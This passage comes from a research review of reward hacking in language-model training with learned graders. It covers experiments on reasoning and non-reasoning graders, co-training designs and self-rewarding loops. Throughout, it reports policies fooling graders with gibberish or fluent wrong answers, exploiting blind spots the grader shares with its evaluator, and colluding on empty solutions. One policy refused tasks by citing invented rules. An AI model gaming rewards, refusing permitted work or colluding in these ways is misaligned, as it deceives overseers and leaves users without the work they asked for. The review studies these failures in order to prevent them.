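Reasoning may not be the cause of these gaps, because the two kinds of grader also differ in how they were trained. Raychev and colleagues did not train policies against a non-reasoning grader trained with GRPO or a reasoning grader trained by imitation, either of which would help to separate the two factors.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Raychev and colleagues computed them by resampling the reference evaluator's verdicts, and there was only one run per setting. Ratings could change a lot even within a run. In a separate comparison with an untrained reasoning grader, a policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460. That 128-point rise is as large as the average gap in the table, so the gaps of 41 points are weak evidence of a difference. The two largest gaps, 269 and 302 points, are stronger evidence.

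Raychev and colleagues checked two settings with a different evaluator, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which compared the policies' best-rated versions on 40 prompts per setting. It chose the policy trained with a non-reasoning grader in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5 percent (95 percent interval 41.7 to 63.1). It chose that policy in 17 of 40 comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter graders and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter ones. The researchers call the result inconclusive because it is consistent with a small advantage for either type of grader.

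The check is evidence that the advantage is smaller than the Elo ratings suggest. For these two settings, the ratings imply win rates of 69 and 82 percent, or about 60 wins in 80. The second evaluator was probably noisier, and noise pulls results toward 50 percent. But noise would have had to reverse about a quarter of the verdicts at random to lower the expected result even to the top of the interval. More likely, part of the advantage reflects preferences specific to the reference evaluator.

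Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and grader, 94 percent of the best-rated stories from the policy trained with the non-reasoning grader had the same opening line. A reader would notice this after a few stories, but an evaluator that sees only two at a time can't, because each opening may be good by itself.

### When a more accurate checkpoint is a worse reward

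Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader every 50 training steps and used each saved version to train a policy.

| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labels | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The grader version that was 79.2 percent accurate on human-written stories trained a better-rated policy than the 82.3 percent version, which had 50 more steps of training. Those steps apparently made the grader worse as a reward, even though they made it more accurate. This is a single comparison without a confidence interval, and Elo ratings varied a lot between snapshots, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

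The benefit of training the grader also seems to depend on how long the policy is trained. The policy trained with the fully trained reasoning grader peaked at a rating of 803, compared with 542 with the untrained grader. The peak came at step 320, and by step 460 the policy's rating had fallen to 501, while the rating from its own grader had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. Training the grader therefore helped considerably if the policy's training stopped in time, but most of the benefit had disappeared by the end. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned math grader, which the policy fooled with gibberish, is a more extreme example of a grader that became more accurate but less robust with training.

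Raychev and colleagues suggest that a grader rewarded only for its verdict may learn reasoning that predicts the labels on its training stories but becomes unreliable on the policy's stories. They did not test this, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains why pairwise grading is especially prone to the problem. A model rarely reaches the right answer to a math problem through invalid reasoning, because there are so many wrong answers, but when there are only two possible verdicts, bad reasoning is often rewarded. The paper compared models' critiques with human ones and found that right verdicts frequently came with flawed critiques.

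Suppose a grader reasons soundly on 60 percent of pairs, always reaching the right verdict, and badly on the other 40 percent, where it is right half the time. Its accuracy is 80 percent, and a quarter of the verdicts that earn a reward come from bad reasoning. Rewarding bad reasoning could also explain why verdict-only training reduced the share of human reasons that Wang and colleagues' graders reproduced.

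Even two graders with the same accuracy on the policy's own stories can have different effects, because some wrong verdicts change the policy more than others. Let Δ measure how much training has already moved the policy toward the better of two stories:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{better})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{worse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{worse})}$$

Here π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, and σ is the logistic function. A right verdict pushes Δ up with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and a wrong verdict pushes it down with strength $\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The constant β controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to the frozen copy.

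When Δ is 0, both pushes have a strength of β/2. When βΔ is 2, a right verdict pushes with a strength of 0.12β and a wrong one with 0.88β, about seven times as hard. An error therefore does the most damage on pairs where the policy has already learned the right preference. Raychev and colleagues use the underlying identity to show that the same error rate can produce different updates, but did not measure whether this happened in their runs.

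*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives another reason why a more accurate grader doesn't always produce a better policy. It squeezed the scores from a perfectly accurate reward closer together without changing their order. The resulting policy was worse than policies trained with less accurate rewards, because small differences in reward make learning slow. This can't explain the story results, since online DPO uses only the grader's choice between two stories, not the size of the difference in their scores.

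### Larger graders

Both studies found that larger graders were usually better rewards. Raychev and colleagues found that the benefit continued after the grader became larger than the policy. In a fit to their 16 runs, each doubling of the grader's size was associated with an average of about 136 more Elo points for non-reasoning graders and 116 for reasoning ones. The trend had exceptions; for example, with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

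In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether a grader's own ability or its lead over the policy protects it from being hacked. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math against untrained graders, which saw the solution but no reference answer. One grader had 3 billion parameters, about six times as many as its policy, and the other had 7 billion, about five times as many as its policy. By about step 26, the smaller grader was accepting half of the wrong answers that it would originally have rejected, while the larger grader reached that point at step 90. Since the smaller grader had the larger relative lead, the result suggests that the lead is not what protects a grader.

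A grader's ability therefore seems to matter more than its lead over the policy, although Wang's 12 combinations of policy and grader were too few to separate the two effects statistically. Size also did not reliably predict how well graders from different model families would perform. Among graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters paired with the same policy, Qwen came to accept 37 percent of the wrong answers it had originally rejected, compared with 67 percent for Llama and 85 percent for OLMo 2.

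### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Varied user instructions | Short stories |
| Label source and reference evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, with long reasoning | 32B Qwen3, without reasoning |
| Training of reasoning graders | Imitation of the label source's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Training of non-reasoning graders | Supervised learning | Supervised learning |
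| Training of policies | Mostly GRPO on scores | Online DPO on pairs |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Better-rated policies | With reasoning graders | Usually with non-reasoning graders |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of reasoning grader. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning graders had no access to the reasoning of their label source, so they correspond to the graders that Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO alone. In both studies, policies hacked these graders, and the grader's rating rose while the reference evaluator's rating fell.

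The results for non-reasoning graders are harder to reconcile. Both studies trained these graders by supervised learning, but policies kept most of their gains only in the story experiment. The pairwise format probably does not explain the difference, since the policy also hacked Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning pairwise grader.

It is also unlikely that the explanation is online DPO keeping the policy close to a frozen copy of itself. KL penalties had not helped Liu and colleagues, and Raychev and colleagues got better ratings with a weaker constraint. With a non-reasoning grader, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest rating from 357 to 1,122.

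The shorter training could explain part of the difference, because Raychev and colleagues may have stopped before the worst of the hacking. The task could also matter. A policy that refuses to write a story would probably lose to one that writes it, whereas a policy that answers general instructions can make a refusal look appropriate. Neither study tested this by changing only the task.

The most plausible remaining explanation is the similarity between grader and reference evaluator. In both studies, the higher-rated policies were trained against the graders that worked most like the reference evaluator. In one study, the evaluator reasons at length, and the successful graders had learned its reasoning. In the other, the evaluator gives a verdict immediately, as did the successful graders, which came from the same model family and were trained on the evaluator's labels. Raychev and colleagues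 acknowledge that their ranking may partly reflect this similarity, but they did not repeat their evaluation with a reasoning evaluator trained on the same votes.

### Inherited blind spots

A *blind spot* is a kind of bad answer that an evaluator consistently accepts. If a grader inherits a blind spot from its label source, and the label source also evaluates the policy, a policy that exploits the blind spot will score higher with both. The exponential model of training shows how misleading these scores can be.

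Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers are good and the grader scores them 0.6 on average. Another 69 percent are poor and score 0.3. The remaining 1 percent exploit the grader, scoring 0.95 despite being worthless. The table shows how the policy changes as training continues.

| Total weight | Exploit's share of answers | Score from the grader, or from a reference evaluator with the same blind spot | Score from a reference evaluator without it |
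|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Both columns score the same answers. Scores from an evaluator without the grader's blind spot rise and then collapse, as is usual in reward hacking, while scores from an evaluator that shares it improve steadily, like the improvement Liu and colleagues saw with reasoning graders. The gap between the grader's score and the reference score measures only the errors that the two don't share.

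Inheritance of this kind is possible. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small language model on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", and then trained a second model on the first one's outputs. The second model learned the misspelling, but that error was in the outputs it was trained on. Liu and colleagues' graders learned from ordinary answers by a range of language models. Those answers are unlikely to have contained many refusals based on invented rules, so the graders must have learned something more general.

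Their ablations suggest that this came through the written reasoning. A score records only how gpt-oss-120b rated one answer. The reasoning also shows how it decides, including when it accepts a claim that a request is forbidden, and a grader that learns this habit may apply it to answers unlike any in its training data. This would explain why graders trained only on scores had different weaknesses from gpt-oss-120b, even when they agreed with it equally often on ordinary answers. It also fits the result for the untrained Qwen3-4B. A policy trained against that grader improved only slightly by gpt-oss-120b's standard, so the weakness that the Llama policy exploited was probably not one the Qwen grader shared with gpt-oss-120b before training.

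The main evidence against this reading is that GPT-4.1 also accepted the exploit. It supplied none of the labels, so the graders can't have learned the weakness from it. Perhaps GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b share the weakness because both come from OpenAI, or most language models have it. If it is common, graders may become vulnerable to it simply by getting better at judging, because the exploits that still work on a good grader are the ones that work on most models.

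Wang's experiments give some support to this alternative. Wang took wrong answers that Qwen graders had accepted and gave them to a Llama grader that had no part in the training. Of the answers it would originally have rejected, the Llama grader accepted 7 to 36 percent when the policy had trained against the 3- or 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader, and hardly any when the policy had trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Some of the answers that the largest Qwen grader accepted were in fact correct, but Wang's program had misread them. The wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A mistake like this can get past many graders without any inheritance.

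The graders' ability can't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. The 4-billion-parameter grader that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85.94 for agreement, and the 8-billion-parameter one trained only with GRPO scored 85.99, yet only training against the first produced an exploit that also worked on gpt-oss-120b. Imitation probably gave the first grader weaknesses shared with its label source, some of which were common to other models. However, the policies found the exploit only after 700 steps or more, and a policy could miss it by chance.

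A grader can also pass on preferences that nobody would notice by reading the policy's training answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge model a favorite animal and had it score lists of numbers or invented syllables written by a student model. The student trained with GRPO on its own lists and received only the scores from the judge, but its preference often shifted toward the judge's animal. The effect was statistically clear in 17 of 46 valid settings, and it typically changed the relative likelihood of two animals by only a few percent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

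This hidden route probably played no part in the Llama policy's refusals, since its graders were Qwen models and the exploit was plainly visible in the text. It could matter more in the story experiment, where the label source, the graders and the policies were all Qwen3 models. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that fine-tuned graders drift back toward their original preferences when the policy's stories no longer resemble the training stories. The reference evaluator and the non-reasoning graders might then agree because of preferences they shared before any training on stories.

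To test this, they propose comparing the reference evaluator with the untrained model it started from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in a policy's training. If the two agree more on the late stories, the reference evaluator is losing what it learned from the Reddit votes.

A more direct test of inherited blind spots would use two label sources from different developers. Researchers would train one set of graders on each source's reasoning, train policies against each set, and have both sources score every policy. If graders inherit blind spots, each policy should score higher with the source its grader was trained on than with the other. If the blind spots are common to most models, both sources should overrate both policies, and only human readers or another kind of check would reveal the problem.

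## Retraining the grader while the policy learns

The graders in both studies stayed fixed while the policies changed. A developer who can still get outside labels during the run can instead use *co-training*, which updates the grader on the policy's latest answers, either alternating with policy updates or in the same step.

The argument for co-training is that a fixed grader fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generators, argues that the main problem is missing supervision on the kinds of output that optimization leads to, rather than inaccuracy. A generator can start producing such outputs within a few hundred updates. Labels on the policy's current answers would cover them, including any exploit the policy is using at the time.

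The developer has to label answers at the right time, though. In the earlier example of an inherited blind spot, only about 10 of 1,000 answers labeled at the start contain the exploit, which may be too few for the grader to learn from. At a total weight of 5, about 110 of 1,000 contain it, and the policy still writes mostly other answers that training can reinforce. By weight 10, the exploit appears in half of the answers and has displaced much of what the policy could do before.

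Updating the grader also creates problems that a fixed grader doesn't have. Rewards from different steps are no longer comparable, because a falling reward can mean a worse policy or a stricter grader. The grader may lose the ability to reject an old exploit once the policy stops producing it and it drops out of the training data. The two models may also *collude*, meaning they settle on answers that earn them both easy reward without getting any better. This can happen without intent, as long as both models' rewards rise when the answers become easier to grade.

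### Fresh labels in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of repeatedly retraining ordinary scalar reward models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reference evaluator with 7 billion parameters labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new grader from the same starting model, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

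The gap between the grader's score and the reference score shrank over the rounds but remained after the fourth. The reference score mostly stopped improving after the third. Training each grader on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from every round. That fits the worry about forgetting, but by round four the full collection was also four times as large as either alternative. Gao and colleagues had found that graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, so some of the improvement over the rounds may come from having more labels.

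Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was reliable, though it discarded whatever the policy had learned. When the policy continued from its previous version, it often failed to recover from early reward hacking, even with a better grader. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still writes, and once nearly every answer contains the exploit, a corrected grader has few others to reward.

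### Cooper: an update at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the grader at every training step, which gives the policy much less time to come to rely on an exploit. The grader, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a math question, a reference answer and a candidate solution, and outputs the probability that the solution is right, without writing out any reasoning. Hong and colleagues first trained it on about 58,700 solutions by 11 language models. They kept only solutions for which the rule-based checker Math-Verify and a language model agreed on whether they were correct.

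Each step of the main run then works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and VerifyRM scores them.
2. Math-Verify checks the same answers against the reference. The program picks one accepted answer at random as the *positive* example.
3. An assistant model rewrites the positive example so that its reasoning leads to a wrong result. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again. A version that Math-Verify rejects becomes the *negative* example.
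4. GRPO updates the policy using VerifyRM's scores.
5. VerifyRM is updated to score the positive example above the negative one, with the Bradley–Terry loss. A question that yields no valid pair is skipped.

The design uses the rule only where it is reliable. On a test set of math answers, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 (96 percent) were right. But it accepted only 63 percent of all the right answers, because it could not parse the others. Rewarding the policy with the rule alone would therefore penalize many right answers. The rule can still supply positive examples for the grader, because those only have to be answers that are almost certainly right.

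The rule checks the negatives less reliably. Of the 738 answers that Math-Verify rejected in the same test, 204 (28 percent) were right. If the assistant keeps the same result but writes it in an unusual form, the rule may reject it, and the grader then learns to give a right answer a low score. This is probably rare, since the assistant starts from an answer that the rule could parse and is told to make it wrong.

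Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems. The table gives the average accuracy over five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| VerifyRM, updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 38.9 for Qwen with the fixed grader, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

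With the fixed grader, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse around step 120, as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated grader, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. VerifyRM's static accuracy was 89.4 percent before the run and stayed near 89.7 percent throughout, so this measure barely distinguished the fixed grader from the updated one, despite their different effects on the policy. VerifyRM writes no reasoning, so the collapse also shows that leaving out written reasoning doesn't make a grader safe. xVerify, which also writes no reasoning, had held up in Huang and colleagues' experiments, although it was less accurate than VerifyRM on Hong and colleagues' test.

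Updating the grader prevented a severe failure, but it improved on the rule alone by only half a point. When Hong and colleagues rounded the grader's scores to 0 or 1, the improvement shrank to 0.4 points. A developer who has a working rule therefore gains little from Cooper, at least on math problems that the rule can mostly parse.

It is also unclear why the updates work. The negatives are well-written solutions with a wrong result, produced by an assistant. No training pair contains gibberish, so if the policy discovers that VerifyRM accepts gibberish, the updates don't directly teach the grader to reject it. Perhaps the constant updates keep changing which odd answers score well, so no exploit works for long enough to spread. Hong and colleagues instead credit the grader's adaptation to the policy as the policy changes. Updating another copy of VerifyRM on pairs made from the original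 policy's answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

VerifyRM gets the least training on hard questions. If the policy solves a question 5 percent of the time and the rule recognizes 63 percent of right answers, 16 attempts produce at least one positive example only about 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, VerifyRM still rewards the policy on that question but learns nothing from it.

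### Reinforcement learning for both models

Cooper's grader learns from pairs by supervised learning, while *RL Tango* (2025) trains both the policy and the grader by reinforcement learning. The two models have separate parameters and take turns training for blocks of updates. The policy solves math problems step by step, and a rule compares its final answer with the reference. The grader judges each step and then the whole solution, and its reward depends on whether its overall verdict matches the rule's. The policy's advantage combines the rule's reward with the grader's judgments of the steps. A solution with *K* steps gets +1/*K* for each step judged correct and −1/*K* for each step judged incorrect, so the policy can't collect more reward by adding steps.

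At first, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the grader quickly learned to reject everything. To counter this, the program multiplies the grader's advantages by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in the same class, right or wrong. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each verdict on a right one counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one, so the wrong ones outweigh the right ones by 3 to 1 overall instead of 9 to 1. The program applies the weight after dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't cancel as the consistency bonus did in Raychev and colleagues' grader.

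Tango's scores on five competition benchmarks were 25.5 percent higher, in relative terms, than with training on the rule alone, averaged over several reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of that gain presumably comes from feedback on individual steps and would appear even if the grader stopped learning. The rule's reward also limits how much the policy can gain by fooling the grader, so Tango is a milder test than a pipeline in which the grader's verdict is the only reward.

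### V1: one model that solves and verifies

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train a single model to write programs and to judge them. For each problem, the model writes four solutions, and unit tests decide which are right. The program then forms pairs of these solutions, and the model scores both members of a pair from 1 to 10. The training objective adds the two tasks together:

$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{verify}}$$

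The first term rewards solutions that pass all the tests. The second rewards scores that agree with the tests. With *v* as a solution's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *y* as 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, each solution in a pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - |v - y|) \quad \text{if } |v - y| \le 0.2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The cutoff at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call *safe bet collapse*, in which the model gives every solution a middling score. Without the cutoff, scoring both solutions 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5. A model that can't tell the solutions apart would average the same reward by guessing 0 or 1, so guessing doesn't improve its average. With the cutoff, scoring both solutions 0.5 earns nothing, while guessing still earns 0.5 on average.

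The *empty solution loop* is a form of collusion in which the model writes empty solutions and then scores them 0. The model earns the full verification reward for scoring two wrong solutions 0, which is easiest when both are empty. If an honest effort solves 10 percent of a set of problems and judges 70 percent correctly, its total reward is 0.1 + 0.7λ, where λ is the weight on the verification reward. A model that writes nothing and rejects everything gets λ, which is more whenever λ is above one third.

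This failure would be much less likely with two separate models, because the solver would get no reward for an empty program and the verifier's reward would not change the solver's parameters. In V1, both rewards act on the same parameters. Even so, the verification reward applies to the text of the verdict, not to the solution, so it probably affects solutions only indirectly. V1 may also contribute to the failure by comparing verdicts on different pairs when it computes advantages. A correct verdict on a trivially easy pair then still counts as better than average and gets reinforced.

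Singh and colleagues block the loop by requiring every pair to contain at least one right solution. A model that writes only empty programs then gets no pairs and no verification reward. The rule also reduces verification training on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, four attempts include a right solution only 19 percent of the time, so the model seldom practices judging solutions to the problems where wrong answers are most common. It also never compares two wrong solutions in training and could learn to assume that at least one is right. That does little harm when it picks the best of several candidates, but it would be a serious flaw in a grader that had to reject them all.

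The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 150 training steps. An ordinary run used all eight samples per problem for solutions, while V1 used four for solutions and four for verdicts. V1 still solved more problems on the first attempt, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, so learning to judge programs apparently helped the model write them.

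V1 also became better at choosing among 16 of its own solutions. On the older version of LiveCodeBench, it reached 53.9 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for a model trained to score solutions one at a time. Learning to judge fresh solutions written during the run gave better results on all three benchmarks than learning to judge solutions the untrained model had written beforehand. This is direct evidence that keeping the verification data current helps.

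None of this shows whether V1 resists reward hacking, because the reward for the model's solutions comes from outside tests, never from its own verdicts. V1 does show that shared parameters can lead to collusion even when those tests label every solution.

### RLAC: a critic that has to prove its objection

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the two models opposing rewards. Their method is meant for tasks where an answer must meet many requirements, such as writing a biography in which every fact should be true, or a program that should work on every input. Checking every fact takes a lot of work, and nobody can list all the inputs on which a program might fail.

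A *critic* therefore reads the answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a doubtful date or an input that would crash the program. An outside *validator* checks only that point. If the objection holds, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. An answer meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so the ideal outcome is the solution of

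$$\max_{\text{policy}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; E\bigl[R(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}, \text{objection})\bigr]$$

where *R* is 1 if the answer survives the objection. In practice, both models learn by DPO over repeated rounds. For biographies, the policy writes 10 answers per prompt and the critic makes 4 objections to each.

Only the critic gains when the policy gives a bad answer that is easy to judge, so the models can't collude as those in V1 could. The critic earns nothing for inventing flaws, because the validator rejects them. The policy can still be rewarded for a bad answer if the critic misses the flaw, but the critic is rewarded if it finds the flaw next time.

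The table shows results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies. An automatic checker computes FactScore, the share of stated facts that are correct according to Wikipedia.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
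| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that checks everything and got a slightly higher score. But the same checker was both the validator in training and the final measure, so neither training nor evaluation would reveal a mistake it makes consistently. The test set also had only 50 biographies.

For programming, Wu and colleagues trained with RLAC on 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests. A method that runs the existing tests on every program used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million tests. Averaged over several benchmarks, RLAC scored 53.2 against the other method's 52.3 with one starting model, and 56.6 against 55.9 with another. The reductions in problems and tests are much more impressive than the gains in score.

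Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to test whether it needs to keep learning. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher FactScore than the learning critic, 0.825 against 0.817, but the policy achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy trained with the learning critic reached 21.6.

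In the programming runs, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The effect on the final policy was small, with HumanEval scores of 92.1 and 93.3 percent, a difference of two out of 164 programming problems.

When random verdicts replaced the validator's, FactScore was 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. The opposed rewards keep the critic searching, but they improve the policy only if something outside the two models determines which one is right.

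### The graders in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a large model that judges its own outputs on tasks such as creative writing. The model first learned to judge from a mix of open-source and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it acts as a "critic" that compares answers in pairs, guided by written rubrics. Moonshot AI also keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to tasks with checkable results.

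The report states that gains on checkable problems also improve the critic's judgment on subjective tasks, where no check exists. This is the claim that matters most for open-ended work, but the description of the critic includes no measurement of it. A suitable test would compare the critic's agreement with human readers on subjective tasks before and after its updates on checkable ones.

K2's overall results are only indirect evidence. In July 2025, it was the top open-source model on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on blind votes by users, though many parts of its training could account for that ranking. It also won 85.0 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, but Liu and colleagues' Llama policy scored even higher on those tasks by refusing to do them.

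Training on definite errors hardly improved the larger J1 model's agreement with human preferences, which gives some reason to doubt that the benefits of such training carry over to preferences. J1 was not updated on a policy's current answers, so the comparison is loose, but it is the closest thing to a measurement of this transfer.

Some of K2's rubrics target known exploits by barring answers from opening with praise for the user or explaining why they are good. The second rule would apply to the self-praise in the Llama policy's refusals, if the critic detected it. *Kimi K2* also reports that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics discourage hedging and favor direct answers. Updates on checkable tasks would not necessarily correct this, since a test of the final result doesn't measure whether the tone suits the evidence.

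*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in merging the two roles. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and used the policy itself as a generative grader, training both its grading and its answers with reinforcement learning. The training data include rubrics, and the report says a small, varied set of human annotations is enough. It calls the scoring highly robust and credits the model's own reasoning, but its account of the method doesn't compare this grader with a separate or fixed one. The report also doesn't say how the developers prevent the kind of collapse that Singh and colleagues had to block.

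### What keeps the reward from becoming too easy

| Design | New labels | Grader updated | Parameters | Protection against easy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Reference evaluator | Between rounds | Separate | Fresh labels on the latest answers |
| Cooper | Rule for positives, rewritten answers for negatives | Every step | Separate | Labels don't depend on the grader |
| Tango | Reference answers | In alternating blocks | Separate | Rule also rewards the policy |
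| V1 | Unit tests | Every step | Shared | Tests reward solutions; cutoff and pairing rule |
| RLAC | Validator | Every round | Separate | Opposed rewards |
| Kimi K2 | Checkable tasks | Continuously | Not specified | Checkable tasks and fixed rubrics |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rubric-guided data, some human annotations | Jointly with the policy | Shared | None described |

DeepSeekMath-V2's cycles fall between these designs, since each policy starts from the grader's parameters but the two then train separately.

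Sharing parameters between the policy and the grader saves memory and, in V1, made the model better at solving problems. It also lets a reward for judging change how the model solves problems, so the developer has to look for answers that make judging trivial and stop rewarding them. With separate models, the main danger is still that the policy finds errors the grader accepts. Updating the grader frequently gives the policy less time to exploit those errors.

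Updating the grader doesn't correct errors in the outside check that supplies its labels. If a wrong program passes V1's tests, the model is rewarded for writing it and again for judging it correct, and more training strengthens both behaviors. The same holds for a false fact that RLAC's validator accepts. Co-training can remove errors that the grader makes and the label source doesn't, but it also teaches the grader the label source's consistent errors on the answers that the policy now writes.

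For stories and advice, fresh labels are expensive and exploits are harder to recognize. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes leaving the reward model unchanged and adding penalties during the run. A separate language model reads the policy's training answers, mainly those with positive advantages, and describes any new exploit it finds. A judge then checks later answers for that pattern, and the policy loses reward for answers that show it. This method can respond quickly without new human labels, but only to exploits the language model detects. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b missed the Llama policy's refusals even when its instructions described them.

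## Letting one model grade itself

All the co-training designs get labels from outside the models, such as from unit tests or reference answers. *Self-rewarding* training needs no outside labels because the model grades its own answers and learns from those grades, so developers could in principle use it on questions that nobody can answer. The worry is that a model with a false belief will use the same belief to grade its answers.

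### The first self-rewarding loops

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B and a small amount of human data. The model first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed language model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction.
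3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better one.

Two rounds of training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9 to 20.4 percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became a slightly better grader, although it was given no new grading examples. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent.

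The model's answers also more than doubled in length. Language-model judges tend to favor long answers, so this may explain part of the higher win rate. Gains in mathematics and logical reasoning were small, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop.

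That loop trains the model's answers, and its grading improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the grading, by having the model judge its own judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each instruction and 11 judgments of each answer. A program picked the answer whose scores varied most, and the model compared its judgments of that answer two at a time. The best and worst judgments then formed another DPO pair. After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for a loop that trained only the answers.

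The judge of judgments soon became biased toward high scores. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63 percent of the time at first, and 98 percent of the time after one round. Training on these preferences raised the average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and its improved agreement with human rankings did not last. The loop had no outside source of feedback to correct the bias, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier had been trained on expert ratings.

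### More convincing wrong answers

Both papers measured progress mainly by GPT-4's verdicts, which a persuasive wrong answer might also win. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, and kept those answers out of training. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Over two rounds, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the share that were correct went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

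Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and asking for a final answer with a brief explanation in a fixed format. With reasoning allowed, on a related set of problems, accuracy started at 83.6 percent, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 8.6 points instead of 73.5. The main result therefore applies to a policy that gets most questions wrong, not to ordinary training on easy mathematics. But self-grading would be most useful on hard questions, where labels are scarcest.

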